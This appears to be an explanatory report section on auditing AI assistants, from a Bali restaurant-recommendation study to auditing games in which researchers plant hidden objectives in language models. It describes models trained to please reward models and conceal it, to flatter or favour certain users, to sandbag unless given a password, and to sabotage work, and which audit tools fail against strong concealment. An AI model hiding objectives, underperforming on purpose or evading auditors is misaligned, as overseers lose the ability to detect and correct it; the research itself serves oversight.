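Audits of assistants can also go wrong when researchers turn free text into data. Software can usually identify items in a feed by a link or a number, but an assistant may call the same café by several names. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Pitenin listed 4,776 restaurants, cafés and bars in two parts of Bali, and collected 2,208 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity to 96 questions that a visitor might ask. The assistants never recommended 85.6% of the places.

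Pitenin found no clear evidence that being listed in a public dataset from Foursquare, a location-data company, made a recommendation more likely. In his first analysis, the odds of a recommendation were 1.70 times as high for listed places as for comparable unlisted ones. But his software often failed to match the names in the answers to the places on his list, and it failed more often for places missing from Foursquare. After he corrected the matching, the ratio fell to 0.84, which was not statistically different from 1.

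An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose assistants recommend 20 of 100 listed places and 20 of 100 unlisted ones, so a listing makes no difference. The software recognizes 18 of the listed places but only 12 of the unlisted ones:

| | Recommended | Recognized by the software | Odds based on recognized names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed on Foursquare | 20 of 100 | 18 | 18 ÷ 82 = 0.22 |
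| Not listed | 20 of 100 | 12 | 12 ÷ 88 = 0.14 |

The odds for listed places now appear to be 1.6 times as high, and the entire difference comes from the auditor's software. Collecting more answers wouldn't help, because the software would keep making the same errors.

A second false result remained after the correction. Places with published opening hours appeared less likely to be recommended (odds ratio 0.54) because Pitenin had added 70 places to the list after assistants mentioned them, and his lookup for those places didn't collect opening hours. He explained the error and disregarded the result.

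Norly, which sells AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, funded and conducted the study. That is a reason for caution, but the company designed the study partly to test the Foursquare idea and published a result that went against it. It also registered its analysis plan before the main data collection.

The corrected findings describe how the assistants behave but don't establish what they were trained toward. Places with their own website had 1.92 times the odds of being recommended, but all four assistants searched the web before answering, so a website may have just made a place easier to find. A higher star rating didn't make a place more likely to be recommended, though it did make a recommended place more likely to come first. Pitenin compares this result with an experiment in which Baig and colleagues gave 12 models a fixed choice of hotels and randomly varied the hotels'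 details. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points. Because the models didn't have to find the hotels first, that experiment isolates how they choose. It can't show that training rewarded them for choosing highly rated hotels, since they could have learned the preference from the many travel guides and reviews in their training text.

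## Tests in which auditors look for a planted objective

The main weakness of the other methods is that auditors can't check their conclusions against the true objective. The Markup never learned for certain whether Amazon's ranking formula had a term for its own brands, and the auditors who put TikTok's signals in different orders still can't tell who was right. Auditing games avoid this problem by planting the objective. One team trains a language model toward an objective and keeps it secret. Other teams investigate the model, and the organizers compare their answers with the planted objective, so they can count mistakes and calculate each method's success rate.

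### A model taught to please its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known of these tests in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly, including things that only a faulty reward model would reward.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training, which had two stages. The model first read invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a dislike of answers that advise people to see a doctor. The researchers then used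 example answers and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal what it was doing.

Marks and colleagues left the other five preferences out of training to test what the model had learned. A model that had learned 47 separate habits would be unlikely to act on the five that training never rewarded, but a model trying to please reward models would act on them. They found that their model did act on unrewarded preferences. The correct answer in the game was therefore the objective itself, and an auditor who reported only that the model puts chocolate in recipes had not found it.

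Four teams looked for the model's planted objective. Three could inspect the model's parameters and training data, and all three found it. They searched the training data, questioned the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many components that often correspond to recognizable concepts. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

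Auditors can discover the model's habits by talking to it. In later tests, automated auditors often began by getting the model to add chocolate to a recipe. But a habit like this can have several causes, and the model had been trained not to explain its behavior. The fourth team could see what the model did but not why, much like someone who runs test accounts on TikTok to study the feed.

One team's failure is limited evidence about the value of access, since that team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a series of research summaries, describes a follow-up in which people who already knew the answer compared eight techniques. Analyzing the training data and examining sparse autoencoder features worked best, though keyword searches helped only someone who knew what to look for. Having the model write as a character other than the assistant, one with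 the same knowledge but no inclination to hide it, was also promising and doesn't require access to the parameters.

### Automated auditors and the value of training data

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. The researchers raised the success rate to 42% by running many agents in parallel and combining their findings. They had also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model might be lower.

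Data search and interpretability tools were both essential to these successes, but they were not fully independent. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the fake Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on data that lacked those documents. The sparse autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a complicated way to search for the incriminating text. An outsider with a company's model but not its training data might get much less from the same tool.

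In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own version of the game, agents given less data did better. Those with only the text from the first training stage soon searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents. Those with data from both stages mostly searched the later data, apparently assuming that bad behavior must start there.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

Testing on a single model can't show whether a technique works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. These include flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

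Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behavior in two ways. They trained some models to imitate 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behavior, and trained others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. After this training, many models would admit to the behavior. Those trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents confessed on 51%. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker method that supplied evasive answers to imitate or a stronger one that also penalized the original confessions. The stronger method cut the rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

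An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It always had a chat interface, where it could also write the system prompt. The table gives its success rate across all the models.

| Added to the chat interface | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
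| Forcing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The scoring behind these rates was lenient, because the agent could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any one was right, even if the other nine were wrong.

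Sheshadri and colleagues call the three best tools black-box tools because they don't require access to the model's parameters. They still require more than an ordinary chat window, where a user can't write the start of the assistant's reply or have the model write the user's side of the conversation. Having the model write the user's side was very effective against the model that favored Anthropic's staff. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated staff from different companies. The agent found the favoritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it with chat alone.

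How the researchers planted the behavior mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. Helped text completion reached 86.6% on the first group. On the second group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the agent do worse. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found a similar gap with a technique that compares a model with a reference version. The technique greatly improved results on models trained on documents but hardly helped with those trained on conversations.

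This pattern may help explain why a user could extract part of the text Anthropic had trained Claude on. A model can sometimes repeat a description of itself that it was trained on, but training only on examples gives it no such description to repeat. Companies commonly train assistants on example answers, so the harder group in AuditBench may be the better guide to much of what outsiders want to know.

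The agent also missed useful evidence. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. One model becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on, and Petri's summaries described this growing enthusiasm directly, but the agent took it for flattery. The adjustment for honesty caused a different problem, since models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those faults.

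### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has something hidden, and the agent is told to find it. An auditor of a commercial assistant doesn't know whether it has a hidden objective, so false alarms matter much more. Suppose a method flags 80% of models with a hidden objective and 20% of models without one. If half the models in a test have a hidden objective, 80% of the flags are correct. If only 50 of 1,000 real assistants have one, the method flags 40 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950, so about 17% of its flags are correct.

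In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they performed worse than they were able to, on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless and did as well as they could, but they had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, that were meant to attract suspicion.

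The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly in 160 hours of work. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, the models that were hiding their full ability. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer brought out the sandbaggers' full ability, but it also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

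The first result shows that auditors with access to a model's internals can be confidently wrong about it. It doesn't show that the auditors were worse than chance, because someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time. The game was about concealed ability rather than a concealed objective, but an odd habit could mislead an auditor looking for either.

Anthropic got a much better result in January 2026 in a blind test of the audit it runs before releasing a model. A human auditor working with an AI agent examined three models trained to sabotage work inside the company, for instance by deleting data, and two normal models. The auditor identified all five correctly. However, the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they did, and the normal ones had not been designed to look suspicious. Together, the two tests suggest that current audits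 can catch open misconduct but may fail when someone has prepared a model to deceive the auditors.

### Reading internal activity as text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to replace the missing training data with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. When a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. The tool uses two further copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

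Error = average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one

If the description leaves out something important, the second copy can't restore it and the error rises. In the finished tools, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. A description can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. Early attempts sometimes produced gibberish that still allowed good reconstruction, so the researchers added a first step in which they trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text.

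In the Marks game, agents with this tool could find the hidden objective without any training data. Typically the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the tool's descriptions of the model's activity, and found the habit labeled as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text didn't help. The new tool didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found, but it helped them connect the habits to their cause. This corresponds to the step outsiders have found hardest in feed audits, getting from a signal to the objective behind it.

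The researchers had some advantages that an outsider would lack. They built the tool from copies of the model under investigation, so it started with whatever that model had learned from the Oxford documents. They also knew from earlier work which layer to read. When a version of the tool read a later layer, its output described particular habits but not reward models. An auditor who had tried only that layer might have concluded that the model had no overall objective.

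The descriptions also include made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur across neighboring words. They could check these claims against the text, but a claim about a model's objective can't be checked that way.

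One way to test a description of a model's activations is to edit it and observe the effect. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to mention a mouse and a house, converted both versions back into activations, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference between them. The ending changed about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something the model was using, but the test covered only one word in a poem, which is very different from an objective.

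In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that it now runs production monitors based on its tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey wrote that the team considers the tools urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so auditors can learn less from what a model writes.

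### Working back to the reward

Auditors in these games describe an objective in words. An auditor might instead try to calculate how much reward each answer earned. As with feeds, many different sets of rewards can explain the same behavior, but a language model provides more evidence than a feed does because it assigns a probability to every possible answer.

Developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used a consequence of this penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, any two answers to the same prompt, A and B, satisfy:

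Reward of A − reward of B = β × [ln(A after ÷ A before) − ln(B after ÷ B before)]

Here "before" and "after" are an answer's probabilities before and after this training, and β is the strength of the penalty. In a simplified version of the earlier example, the assistant that comments on a weak business plan has only two possible answers. Training raises the probability of the flattering answer from 50% to 80% and lowers that of the candid one from 50% to 20%. The bracket equals ln 1.6 − ln 0.4, about 1.39. If β is 0.1, the flattering answer received 0.14 more reward than the candid one. An analyst who doesn't know β can still tell that the flattering answer received more reward, and can compare this gap with gaps between other answers.

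The calculation gives the combined reward, so the analyst still couldn't say whether the difference of 0.14 came from users' thumbs-up ratings or from the main grader. It also requires the model's probabilities from before training, which companies rarely release for commercial assistants. If training stopped before reaching the best balance, the result would be wrong by an unknown amount.

More fundamentally, the formula produces an answer even if there was no reward. Half of the AuditBench models first acquired their behavior through training on documents that described it, and were then trained not to confess it. An analyst who compared their probabilities before and after the first stage could calculate a "reward" for flattery, although that stage had only trained the models to predict documents.

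### From planted objectives to real assistants

A planted objective could be easier to find than an accidental one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a real fault might come from many influences spread across training. The fake Oxford documents are an extreme case because they stated the cause in plain English, while a company that accidentally rewards flattery leaves no document explaining that it did so.

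A planted objective could also be harder to find than a real one. The researchers who planted the objectives trained their models to resist questioning, which few developers would do by accident. Taylor and colleagues add that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about doing so, so auditors can't catch it by reading its reasoning. A model that developed the same behavior for its own purposes might reveal it in its written reasoning, or might adapt to the auditors and be harder to catch. Because planting a fault could make it either easier or harder to find, the 35.5% success rate in AuditBench doesn't estimate the chance that an audit would find a real one.

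Evidence from real faults is rarer, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a case in which researchers traced one to its cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activity suggested that it had inferred, on slight evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, it still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions led the researchers to look for a fault in the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with answers still in the original language.

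Nobody at Anthropic wanted this behavior, and no one could have predicted it from the model's published rules. It came from the examples the model was trained to imitate, which the researchers could confirm only because they had the training data. An outsider with the same tool might have found the model's assumption about the user, but could then have wrongly attributed the behavior to a reward for matching people's native languages.

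Several newer techniques have similar requirements. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) helped an auditor find hidden behaviors by comparing each neuron in a model with the same neuron before the final training. This works when developers publish both versions of the model, but the companies behind the most widely used assistants generally publish neither.

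Outside evaluators have usually had even less access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose earlier in development, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo is trying to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the games give its argument some support, because the auditors who traced a behavior to its cause nearly always had access to the training data or the model's internal activity.
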